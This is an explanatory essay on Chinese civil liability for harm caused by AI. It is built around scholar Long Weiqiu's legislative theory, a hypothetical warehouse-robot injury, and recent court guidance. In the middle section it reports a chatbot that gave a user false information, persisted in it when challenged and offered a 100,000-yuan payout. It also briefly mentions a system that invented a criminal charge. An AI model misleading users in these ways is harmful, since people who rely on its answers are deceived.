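# Long Weiqiu on Civil Liability for Harm Caused by AI

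## Who is Long Weiqiu, and what does Chinese law say about harm caused by a machine?

Long Weiqiu (龙卫球) is a civil-law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing who writes on how legislation should respond to artificial intelligence. Civil liability is the duty to compensate another person for harm, and China has no special statute on who bears that duty when an AI system causes the harm. The Beijing lawyer Liang Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, found no law aimed directly at AI. The 2026 legislative plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, lists AI only among the subjects for research and drafting. Any analysis of who is liable, including Long's, therefore has to start from the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, and the older Product Quality Law.

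Long was dean of Beihang's law school by June 2012, when the school's news list (2012) recorded a lecture by "Dean Long" to officials of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Finnish China Law Center introduced him as dean and a Fulbright Scholar when it hosted his lecture in Helsinki on 29 November 2017 on the codification of Chinese civil law, which was then still under way. An undated profile, *Long Weiqiu*, on the site of RCSSTEAP, a space-science training centre at Beihang, also lists him as dean and gives his research interests as civil and commercial law and space law. An author's note from 2019 gives only "professor and doctoral supervisor", so he may have left the deanship by then.

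In December 2017, the law school posted two articles that show Long's work moving from civil law toward technology. *The Legislative Significance and Innovations of the General Provisions of the Civil Law* (2017) belongs to his original field, while *Constructing a New Type of Property Right in Data* (2017) applies civil-law concepts to technology. Long (2019) then turned to AI, arguing in *"Technology-Society+Economy" Paradigm of AI Legislation* that lawmakers should consider its social effects as well as economic growth. The article's abstract does not mention compensation for harm.

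### A robot, a visitor and 200,000 yuan

An invented case illustrates how the existing rules work. A logistics company runs robots that carry shelves around its warehouse. On a Monday, the robots' producer sends out a software update. On Thursday, one robot fails to stop at a marked crossing and breaks a visitor's leg. Earlier that morning, an employee at the control desk had noticed the robot braking late but let it keep running.

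The visitor's losses come to 200,000 yuan: 90,000 for medical and nursing costs, 60,000 for lost wages and 50,000 for a lasting disability. If someone is liable, the visitor can recover all of this under article 1179 of the National People's Congress' *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2020), the part of the Code on compensation for wrongs outside contract. The visitor could also get damages for serious mental harm (article 1183).

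### Suing the company that runs the robot

The default rule is fault liability, under which the person who caused the harm pays only if they acted intentionally or negligently. Under the first paragraph of article 1165, the visitor would sue the logistics company, which operates the system, and would have to prove the injury, the causal link and the company's fault. Putting the update into service without a trial run, or leaving the crossing open while the robots were still adjusting to it, might count as fault. If the visitor can't prove fault, the claim fails, even if the robot performed badly.

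The visitor may have a stronger claim under Article 1198. Those who run hotels, shops, stations and other business or public premises must keep people there safe, and must compensate for harm if they neglect that duty. A warehouse that admits visitors arguably counts, although the article's examples are all places that the public uses. However, if a third party's act caused the harm, the third party pays, and the business that neglected its duty bears only a supplementary share, which it can then reclaim from the third party. The logistics company would probably argue that the robot's producer is that third party.

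Presumed fault helps victims more than ordinary fault liability because the defendant must prove the absence of fault. Under the second paragraph of article 1165, it applies only where a statute provides for it, and no article in the tort book does so for robots or software. This can produce odd results. If the robot runs into the visitor, the visitor has to prove negligence, but if it knocks a stack of crates onto the visitor, article 1255 requires whoever stacked the crates to prove that they were not at fault.

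### The employee at the control desk

The visitor would have little reason to sue the employee, because article 1191 makes an employer liable when a member of staff harms someone while carrying out a work task. The visitor must show that the employee's conduct caused the injury and occurred in the course of the job. Article 1191 sets no standard of care, so it is most naturally read as requiring the visitor to show also that the employee was at fault under article 1165, here by ignoring the late braking. The company cannot avoid liability by proving that it chose and trained its staff with care.

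After paying, the company can recover from the employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Letting a robot keep running after one late stop looks more like an ordinary misjudgement, while switching off an alarm to save time would look more like gross negligence. If the employee came from a staffing agency, the logistics company still pays because it received the labour, and the agency is liable for a corresponding share if it was at fault.

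### Suing the producer

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault, and under article 1166 it applies only where a statute says so. The most important such provision for the visitor is article 1202, which requires the producer to pay if a defect in a product causes harm. Article 1203 allows the visitor to claim against either the producer or the seller, even without a contract with them. A seller who has paid can recover from the producer if the defect came from the producer, and a producer who has paid can recover from the seller if the seller's fault caused the defect. Under article 1204, both can also recover from a third party, such as a carrier, whose fault made the product defective.

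The NPC Standing Committee's *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China (Revision 2018)* (2018) defines a product in article 2 as something processed or manufactured for sale, excluding buildings. A warehouse robot plainly qualifies. Article 46 contains two tests for a defect, as lawyers at the firm King & Wood explain in Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026). A product is defective if it fails a national or industry standard that protects people or property or, where there is no such standard, if it poses an unreasonable danger. In practice, even when a product meets the standard, courts also examine whether it was as safe as a reasonable person would expect.

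Two cases about automatic emergency braking in cars show how that expectation can decide the outcome. A district court in Huaihua found an electric car defective because its braking system fell well short of the seller's marketing, despite a disclaimer in the manual. The Taizhou Intermediate People's Court found no defect in a system that could not detect certain targets, because the manual had clearly warned of this. The robot's producer would no doubt cite the Taizhou decision. But that reasoning fits a buyer who has the manual better than it fits a visitor who has never seen it, and a court could reasonably treat the two differently.

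The visitor has to prove the defect, the loss and the causal link between them. For someone with no access to the robot's software that sounds hopeless, but Chambers describes several ways in which courts lighten the load:

- Once a claimant offers initial evidence that the product may be defective and that harm occurred, courts tend to make the producer or seller prove that it was sound.
- They usually presume the causal link if there is a high likelihood that the defect caused the injury.
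- The visitor can ask the court to order a technical inspection, or to collect records that only the producer holds.
- If the producer withholds such records without good reason, the court may presume the disputed fact against it.

So the visitor might get quite far with camera footage of the missed stop and proof that the update had arrived three days earlier.

The producer has three statutory defences and must prove any it relies on. It can show that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when it did so, or that science at that time could not have revealed the defect (the development-risk defence). A victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages (article 1173), and a victim who deliberately caused the harm recovers nothing (article 1174). The visitor has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury and whom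 to sue.

The producer's duties continue after the sale. Under article 1206, a producer or seller who discovers a defect in a product already in circulation must promptly stop sales, issue warnings, recall the product or take similar steps, and is liable for any additional harm caused by delay or inadequate measures. If another customer had reported a missed stop on the Tuesday and the producer had left the update running until Thursday, the producer would have a weak defence to the visitor's claim. It might also owe punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the loss. Article 1207 allows these when someone knowingly makes or sells a defective product, or fails to take effective remedial measures, and death or serious damage to health results. The article doesn't set a multiple or ceiling for them.

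All this depends on the Product Quality Law, which the legislature last amended in December 2018. The market regulator published a draft revision for comment in October 2023. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025), the draft had not become law by that edition. The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 does not list the revision, and the committee's decision of 6 November 2026 amending fifteen laws does not change the Product Quality Law. The 2018 text therefore appears to be the one a court would apply today.

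### Highly dangerous activities

Article 1236 imposes strict liability on anyone who harms another by engaging in a highly dangerous activity. The claimant must prove that the activity took place and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove a defect or fault. The articles that follow cover nuclear facilities, civil aircraft, explosive or toxic materials, work at height or with high voltage, underground excavation and high-speed rail. The defences vary by activity. An aircraft operator avoids liability only by proving that the victim caused the harm intentionally, while a railway operator can also rely on force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control, and can ask for a reduction if the victim was grossly negligent.

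A shelf-carrying robot resembles none of these. The wording of article 1236 is open enough for the visitor to try a claim, but a court seems unlikely to put moving shelves indoors in the same category as reactors and explosives. The category depends on the physical activity, not on who or what controls it, so an aircraft flown by software would fall under article 1238 just as a piloted one does.

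### Dividing the loss

The visitor may well succeed against both companies, the producer for a defective update and the operator for putting it into service untested. If either failure alone would have caused the whole injury, article 1171 makes the companies jointly and severally liable, so the visitor can collect the full 200,000 yuan from either one. If the injury required both failures, article 1172 makes each company liable only for its own share, and the visitor bears the risk that one of them is insolvent. For example, if the court assigned 70% of the responsibility to the producer, the producer would owe 140,000 yuan and the operator 60,000. Each would owe 100,000 if the court could not determine the shares. If the visitor had stepped onto the crossing while reading a phone, the court might first reduce the damages by, say, a tenth, leaving 180,000 yuan to divide.

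### Where the rules strain

The drafters of the product rules had in mind products that are finished when they leave the factory, but the producer updated this robot after selling it. Suppose the robot braked properly when it was sold in 2024, and the update in 2026 created the fault. Read literally, the second defence clears the producer even though it caused the defect, because the defect did not exist when the robot went into circulation. Chambers explains the defence as one for defects that the victim or a third party introduced, and on that reading it does not protect a producer whose own update caused the defect. A court could also treat the update as a fresh act of putting a product into circulation.

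Neither solution easily covers a robot that keeps learning from the warehouse where it works. If the robot picked up its bad habit from how the operator's staff moved around it, the producer can argue with some justification that the defect arose later, in the warehouse. The visitor then again has to prove that someone was at fault.

A defect can also be hard to find. A learned model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings that a computer adjusted by working through examples, and no programmer wrote the rule for when to brake. An inspector may find no faulty line of code and may be unable to reproduce the robot's failure to detect a person. The courts' readiness to shift the burden of proof helps the injured person here, because a collision at a marked crossing is decent initial evidence of a defect.

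The harder dispute would be over the development-risk defence. The producer will argue that no test could have found the one combination of lighting and clothing that made the model fail to detect a person. The visitor can reply that engineers have long known that learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions. The wording seems to favour the producer, because the defence depends on whether science could detect the defect, not on whether people knew of the general risk. But if a large simulation would have exposed the fault, then it was detectable, even if the producer chose not to pay for one. If the update counts as newly put into circulation, the court judges the producer by the testing methods of 2026 rather than those of 2024, which makes the defence harder to prove.

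After a successful defence, the duty to warn and recall still applies once the defect comes to light. But the first victim goes uncompensated unless someone was at fault, and no insurer covers the loss. In road accidents, the vehicle's compulsory insurer pays first under article 1213. But as Ding points out, insurers still base their premiums on human fault, and no compulsory insurance covers system failure or a defective algorithm.

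Software supplied as a service is hard to fit within the definition of a product. Suppose the robot's navigation runs on a remote server and is supplied by a separate software company for a monthly subscription. That company has arguably manufactured nothing for sale, and the Hangzhou Internet Court has already refused to treat a generative AI service as a product. Article 2 of the current Product Quality Law is circular, defining products as "products" made for sale. The draft revision, the *Product Quality Law (Draft for Public Comment)* (2023), would define them as *wupin* (物品), a word for articles or physical things, so it would not obviously help.

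The visitor in the warehouse can still sue the robot's producer, who is strictly liable for a machine that does not stop for people, whoever supplied the navigation. The producer can try to recover from the software company under article 1204 if that company was at fault. Someone harmed by an online service with no machine attached has no such producer to sue, and must prove fault if the service is not a product.

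## What has Long proposed on AI, liability and legal personality?

Searches turned up no text, interview or talk in which Long discusses civil liability for AI or whether an AI system should have legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Online indexes have patchy coverage of Chinese law journals, so he may well have written on both. The points about liability below are therefore inferred from his general theory of what AI legislation should aim for, which leaves most questions about liability open.

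### The "technology–society + economy" paradigm

A Wuhan University journal posted Long's article online on 27 December 2019. In the abstract, Long argues that technology legislation has followed a "technology–economy" paradigm since the start of the modern era. Lawmakers aimed to promote the use of inventions and economic growth, and they succeeded for two or three hundred years. He thinks this approach has stopped working, partly because lawmakers who looked only at growth neglected technology's effects on society, and the resulting risks have become steadily more serious.

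That complaint applies to technology law in general. Long adds that AI affects society more strongly than earlier technologies did because it has great disruptive power and cognitive abilities. He argues that its use therefore creates an urgent need for social rules, and above all for concern with *ren de jiazhixing* (人的价值性), roughly the worth of human beings. The article's keywords include "autonomous technology", but the abstract's argument is based on disruption and cognition, not autonomy.

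Long's remedy is a "technology–society + economy" paradigm, in which the law pursues social and economic ends together. He pairs it with four principles but does not name them in the abstract. He also wants AI legislation to lead the way for the rest of technology law.

Long's historical claim is too broad if "technology legislation" includes the law of compensation. The Product Quality Law, in force when he wrote, did more than promote growth, since it already made producers pay for injuries caused by defective products. His description fits statutes that promote research and industry much better.

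The plus sign keeps economic growth as a goal, but in the abstract Long does not say which goal should prevail when a rule that protects people also makes a useful product more expensive. This is a more practical difficulty, because liability law constantly involves that choice.

"Society" is also very broad. *AI Legislation in China* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation often treat AI as uniform and its risks as if they all arrived at once. It proposes that lawmakers ask whether a system's capability and intelligence match each other and suit the task. Long's dual structure does not by itself distinguish a warehouse robot from a chatbot, though his four principles might.

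### Fault or strict liability?

Long's theory probably bears most directly on compensation in the case of the development-risk defence. The usual economic justification for this defence is that producers will hold back new products if they must pay for dangers nobody could have found. But the defence leaves the injured person to bear the loss, which looks like the neglect of society that Long criticises.

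Suppose a producer has 10,000 warehouse robots in use, and an undetectable defect injures one visitor a year at a cost of 200,000 yuan. With the defence, the visitor bears the whole loss unless someone else was at fault. Without it, the producer could spread the cost across the robots at 20 yuan each per year. If the defect injured 500 people a year, the cost would rise to 10,000 yuan per robot and might end the business, but a robot with a one-in-twenty chance of injuring someone each year is hard to justify even on economic grounds.

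The better argument for the defence is that a producer can't price a danger it doesn't know about, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. A lawmaker who accepted Long's paradigm could abolish the defence for bodily injury but keep it for property damage, or keep it entirely and either set up a compensation fund or require insurance. Each option gives weight to both society and the economy. The paradigm makes it harder to justify leaving the victim with nothing, but it does not require strict liability.

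Long's abstract contains even less about ordinary fault liability. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system carelessly would owe compensation under a fault rule, and nothing in the abstract suggests that this is inadequate. His concern for human worth might support presuming fault where patients cannot see how the system reached its answer. That would be a modest change, because the hospital could still avoid liability by proving it took proper care.

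### Producers, operators and users

The abstract assigns no duties to producers, operators or users, but its emphasis on cognitive ability suggests an argument. The more a machine perceives and decides for itself, the less its operator controls each movement, and the stronger the case for placing the loss on the company that designed and trained it. A user who only tells a household robot to clean the kitchen has even less control than an operator.

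This reasoning weakens when the operator chooses where the machine works, delays its updates or supplies the data it learns from. In the warehouse case, the producer wrote the update, but the logistics company decided to let visitors cross the robots' path. Long's theory offers no way to divide the 200,000 yuan between them, so a court would still need rules about defect, fault and causation.

### Should an AI system have legal personality?

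In the paper's abstract, Long treats AI as a technology that the law must regulate, and he justifies regulation partly by the worth of human beings. Both points fit better with treating AI as an object than with giving it rights, but they do not rule out legal personality. The law regulates companies closely, yet it also lets them own property and be sued because this is convenient for people.

The main question for an injured person is whether the robot would have any money. If the visitor could sue only the robot, and the robot owned nothing, a judgment for 200,000 yuan would be worthless, and the producer and operator would escape a debt that one or both of them would otherwise owe. That result would be very hard to reconcile with Long's emphasis on society. A compulsory fund behind the robot could pay the judgment, but lawmakers could create the same fund without making the robot a legal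 person.

### The Civil Code or a new statute?

Long wants legislation on AI, but this does not show that he thinks the Civil Code's liability rules are inadequate. His article appeared a year before the Code took effect, and his Helsinki lecture on codification, where he discussed how the new code related to existing civil law, was earlier still, so neither can be read as a judgment on the finished Code. It is also impossible to trace any change in his views from only one dated text on AI.

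Lawmakers could follow Long's paradigm in an AI statute and still leave compensation entirely to the Code. The statute might, for example, require safety tests and human supervision, and a breach of those duties would help a claimant prove fault. To impose strict liability or presumed fault for AI as such, lawmakers would have to write it into a statute. A court persuaded by Long's theory could interpret "defect" or "fault" broadly, but could not create a new category of strict liability.

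Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress, told a Beijing forum that AI needed regulation but a comprehensive law was not urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou was also reluctant to adopt the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses. By June 2026 the official position had moved somewhat, and the *Twenty-First Century* commentary described China as committed to doing more research on AI legislation and moving the drafting forward.

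## How do other Chinese scholars and the courts answer the same questions?

China's Supreme People's Court issued its first national guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The guidance makes fault liability the default, keeps product liability for machines such as self-driving cars, and holds people and companies responsible for what an AI system does. Chinese scholars had argued over all three points since at least 2017, and some wanted a quite different result.

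### Can the machine itself be liable?

In *On the Legal Subjecthood of the "Electronic Person"*, Guo Shaofei (2018) proposed a new kind of legal person, a machine or software system with human-like intelligence and some autonomy. Cash machines and automatic share-trading systems don't qualify, because they only carry out preset steps. Guo mainly argued that a system which judges and decides for itself is no longer purely an object under human control. The law has also widened its idea of a person before, and Guo thought governments were starting to do so again. Japan entered a robot seal called Paro in a household register in 2010, a US road safety agency told Google in 2016 that its driving software could count as a "driver", and Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen in 2017.

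These precedents carry little weight. The US agency was interpreting vehicle safety standards, and the European Parliament, which Guo also cites, only asked for a study of electronic personality as one option among several. Shi Guanbin (2019) notes in *On the Civil Legal Personality of AI* that Sophia's developers had planned its apparently intelligent interviews in advance.

The argument from autonomy is harder to dismiss. Feng Jie (2019), in *Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of AI Entities*, replies that a legal person needs a will, which includes the ability to understand that an act is forbidden. A chimpanzee that stops stealing bananas after a beating has learned only that stealing leads to pain. Feng thinks a robot that corrects its own behaviour also lacks any understanding that an act is forbidden. Companies are different because humans make their decisions and the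 law attributes those decisions to the company.

Feng's test has trouble with newborn babies, who are legal persons and understand no rules at all. Shi raises much the same objection against other scholars who tie personality to the human mind. But Feng also has a practical argument that works whatever one thinks about the will. A robot starts out owning nothing, so somebody else has to put up the money:

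- If the owner, producer or user pays, the robot is simply their tool.
- If they set up a compensation fund, the fund is the legal person that pays.
- If they buy compulsory insurance, as car owners do, the insurer spreads the loss.

None of these arrangements requires the robot to be a person. Feng compares treating it as one to letting a pet owner set aside a sum as the animal's "own property" and then refuse to pay a bitten passer-by more than that sum. Feng allows one exception, for a robot that can itself profit from its work.

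Shi, a civil-law professor at Hainan University, sees no theoretical obstacle to legal personality for robots and outlines how it could work. Every robot would leave the factory with compulsory liability insurance, and the sum insured would serve as its starting assets, much as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold the robot's earnings, but victims could claim against them once the insurance had paid out. The owner could then insure the robot again. If no insurer would cover it, the robot would have to stop work, and an owner who let it keep working uninsured would be jointly liable for any harm it then caused.

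Suppose the warehouse robot is insured for 150,000 yuan and has earned its owner 30,000. The injured visitor, with losses of 200,000 yuan, would receive 180,000. The law would still have to settle whether the visitor can claim the last 20,000 from the producer or the operator. If so, giving the robot legal personality adds nothing to what insurance alone would provide, and if not, it leaves the visitor worse off. Shi accepts that product liability or special insurance could deal with self-driving accidents, and concludes that legal personality is feasible but not urgent.

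Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2021), in *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, add that liability encourages prevention only if it falls on the people who design, make and run the robot. Ordering the robot itself to pay would not make it more careful, and it can't recall or repair itself.

Long has no documented position on any of this. Feng's premise that law exists for human benefit is close to Long's emphasis on human worth, but Shi also starts from human benefit and is much more open to legal personality for AI. The premise therefore isn't enough to tell which of them Long would agree with.

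### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court dealt with both personality and fault in a case it had decided by January 2026. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot kept producing replies that the campus existed, along with an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's official admissions information, the next reply stated that the earlier information was wrong and included a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

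The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a declaration of intent, the step that makes a promise binding. It also held that the chatbot could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the promise did not bind the company. Liang could not rely on strict liability because the court declined to treat the service as a product. The company argued that it had taken proper care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss.

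Liang lost the case, and *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"* (People's Court Daily, 2026) describes it as the country's first tort case over an "AI hallucination", meaning false output that looks plausible. The case was fairly easy because Liang spotted the mistake during the conversation, and it is hard to see how it had cost 9,999 yuan. A case in which a patient took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would be much harder. The same newspaper mentions a later dispute in which a court did hold the provider liable, after its system had invented a criminal charge.

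### Product liability or fault?

Ning and Li think fault liability no longer works once the machine is in control, because the person in a self-driving car is only a passenger and it makes no sense to call the software negligent. They would therefore apply strict product liability, adapted to AI. The designer would be liable alongside the producer, because different firms often design and produce the machine. A victim would only have to show from the machine's outward behaviour that its design caused the harm. The designer would then have to prove that the design was sound or had not caused the injury.

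They would keep the development-risk defence but deny it to designers who blame the machine's learning. If a car learns to park by drifting and hits someone, the designer knew that the car could learn and should have ruled out that manoeuvre. The same reasoning would help the warehouse visitor if the robot had learned the harmful behaviour after the sale.

Ning and Li are less convincing when they propose treating any design that violates ethical norms as defective. They ask whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians first but don't answer, and a producer can hardly design to a standard that leaves this question open. They also say that a user whose misuse causes an accident should be solely liable, which is too simple for accidents that involve both misuse and a defect.

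Their proposal mostly concerns machines. Zheng Zhifeng (2024), in *Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability*, argues that a product need not be tangible. In Zheng's view, even AI-generated information could be a product, and lawmakers would have to separate products from services type by type. Liang's chatbot might then have fallen under strict liability, although Liang would still have had to show a loss.

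Under Zheng's approach, courts would also have to consider software updates and self-learning when a producer argues that a defect arose after the sale. Zheng would presume causation in some cases and distinguish systems that assist a human from systems that replace one. The law could limit the development-risk defence by treating riskier systems more strictly and requiring producers to keep monitoring their products.

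Hong Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects both the expansion of product liability and legal personality for AI. Wu distinguishes legal risk from danger and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Such software can treat people unfairly, but it is not dangerous in the way explosives are. A fault rule lets the court examine what each party did, and Wu would make it fairer to victims by requiring more transparency and the disclosure of evidence. Wu does not want presumed fault to spread much further.

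Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and corrections in the attribution logic of tort liability legislation for artificial intelligence*, makes another argument against using risk classes in tort law. The classes come from European regulation, which belongs to administrative law and protects the public interest. Xu argues that lawmakers confuse administrative law with tort law when they base tort liability on a system's risk class, and that liability should depend on the kind of right at stake.

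The Civil Code's rule on highly dangerous activities bases strict liability on physical danger. This suggests that a dangerous AI system might deserve strict liability because of what it does, which is still compatible with Wu's objection to relying on the label alone.

Wu's approach is weakest when an accident happens even though everyone took proper care. Disclosure helps a victim prove fault, but here there is no fault to prove, so under Wu's general rule the victim bears the loss. Ning and Li would usually make the designer pay. Wu can reply that making a company pay won't prevent an accident it had no way of preventing, but that answers only the argument about prevention, and the victim is still left with the medical bills.

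Ning and Li want to compensate victims without holding back new technology, which matches Long's wish for AI law to serve society as well as the economy. Wu also gives weight to both aims, so Long's documented views do not show whether he sides with Wu or with Ning and Li. Long differs from Xu in emphasis, since he treats social risk as a reason for new legislation, while Xu wants to deal with most of that risk outside tort law.

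### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

The Supreme People's Court released its *Opinions on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The document has 24 articles and took effect the same day. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it is a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It carries considerable practical authority but only guides courts in applying existing law.

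Article 3 restates the Civil Code's default rule that liability requires fault unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. To judge fault, courts must weigh how and where the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. They must also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent the harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

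This is close to Wu's position, though Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *Using the Judiciary to Fasten a "Safety Belt" on AI*, objects that the standard of fault is still not practical enough. The objection seems fair, because Article 3 does not settle whether a system's high autonomy counts for or against its user. A judge could conclude that the user had little control and was not at fault, or that the user was careless to rely on the system.

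Product liability remains one of the statutory exceptions. Sun Haoliang explains in *Translating the Rules* (2026) that it covers AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars. Courts should consider a product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had when deciding whether it is defective. A warehouse robot should also be covered, so the injured visitor could still sue its producer without proving fault. Sun's account does not support Zheng's broader idea that generated information might itself be a product.

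**Operators.** Under Article 7, companies that provide generative AI services are liable for content their system produces that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights if they fail to act promptly after the victim notifies them. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's identity. *The Supreme People's Court Draws Red Lines for AI* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Court's research office, defended this rule by arguing that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every output.

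That reason is persuasive for a single false answer that nobody could have predicted, but much weaker if the provider knows that its system regularly invents criminal records. People's Court Daily reports that the Court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, would not rule out applying article 1197 of the Civil Code in such cases. Under that article, an online service provider that knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights is jointly liable if it did nothing, even if it received no notice. Wu likewise argues that notice rules should not automatically protect providers from liability.

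Article 7 covers only rights such as reputation and privacy. A person who became ill after following a chatbot's medical advice would presumably have to rely on article 3 and prove fault.

**Users.** A user who maliciously prompts a system to produce unlawful content is liable for the harm, and so is the provider if it ignores a notice. The Court takes a similar approach to driver assistance. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault together cause an accident, the victim can sue the driver and the producer or seller in one lawsuit, as National Business Daily (2026) reports in *Blame-Shifting at the Last Moment Becomes History*. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV News (2026), in *A Judicial Yardstick for AI Disputes*, that article 1172 of the Civil Code would then divide the loss between them. Dividing the loss is more sensible than Ning and Li's rule that a careless user should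 pay alone.

Courts can also order carmakers, sellers and operators to hand over complete records of what the driving system did. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, had argued for shifting more of the burden of proof to the party with the data. The Court did not go that far, though it repeated the existing rule against parties that withhold evidence without good reason.

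People's Court Daily (2026), in *People-Centred, Intelligence for Good*, reports that courts may excuse a developer from liability if they release open-source code for free and publicly explain its functions and safety risks. Wu favours an exemption for fully open, non-commercial systems, while Zheng sees no need for a separate defence. The Court put its rule among the articles on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether a developer could rely on it against a personal injury claim.

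Shen said the biggest dispute during the drafting was whether the rules would hold back technology and industry. The Court's stated principles of putting people first, supporting innovation and maintaining safety resemble Long's pairing of social and economic aims. But they are broad enough for almost anyone in this debate to accept, and no evidence links Long to the drafting.

Judges had begun to address robots before the Opinions appeared. In June 2026, Wang Jiangqiao of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court outlined "layered liability" for harm by AI-powered robots, according to Yonnex Li (2026) in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*. Companies now use such robots in factories and warehouses, among other places.

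### What new legislation might change

China still has no general AI law. The outline of its current five-year plan calls for work on rules about the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, but does not specify whether liability should be fault-based or strict.

Seven experts circulated a draft statute in March 2024, which the US research centre CSET translated as Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The listed drafters include Zheng and Zhao Jingwu, Long's colleague at Beihang University, but not Long. Zhao's participation is not evidence of Long's views.

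Article 7 of the draft makes developers, providers and users bear the "corresponding legal liabilities" for their activities, but that wording alone does not establish whether a victim must prove fault. According to CSET's introduction, the draft also specifies situations in which each group is liable for the misuse of AI tools. Xu complains that the expert drafts in circulation lean towards European risk classes and leave the basis of tort liability vague.

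Some of the other duties could do more to help an injured person prove fault. Providers would have to disclose their systems' limits and potential risks, and developers and providers would have to set up human supervision. Article 26 encourages liability insurance but does not require it, so it would not guarantee victims the money that Shi's scheme or a compulsory fund is meant to provide.

Legislation on cars is further along. In August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on self-driving cars. While the automated system is active, the carmaker or importer would be responsible for traffic violations. Cars that only assist the driver would remain under the ordinary rules. These provisions concern violations and do not specify who compensates an injured person.

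A mandatory national safety standard for driver-assistance systems will affect compensation more directly when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A victim who proved that a car failed the standard would not also have to show that it was unreasonably dangerous.
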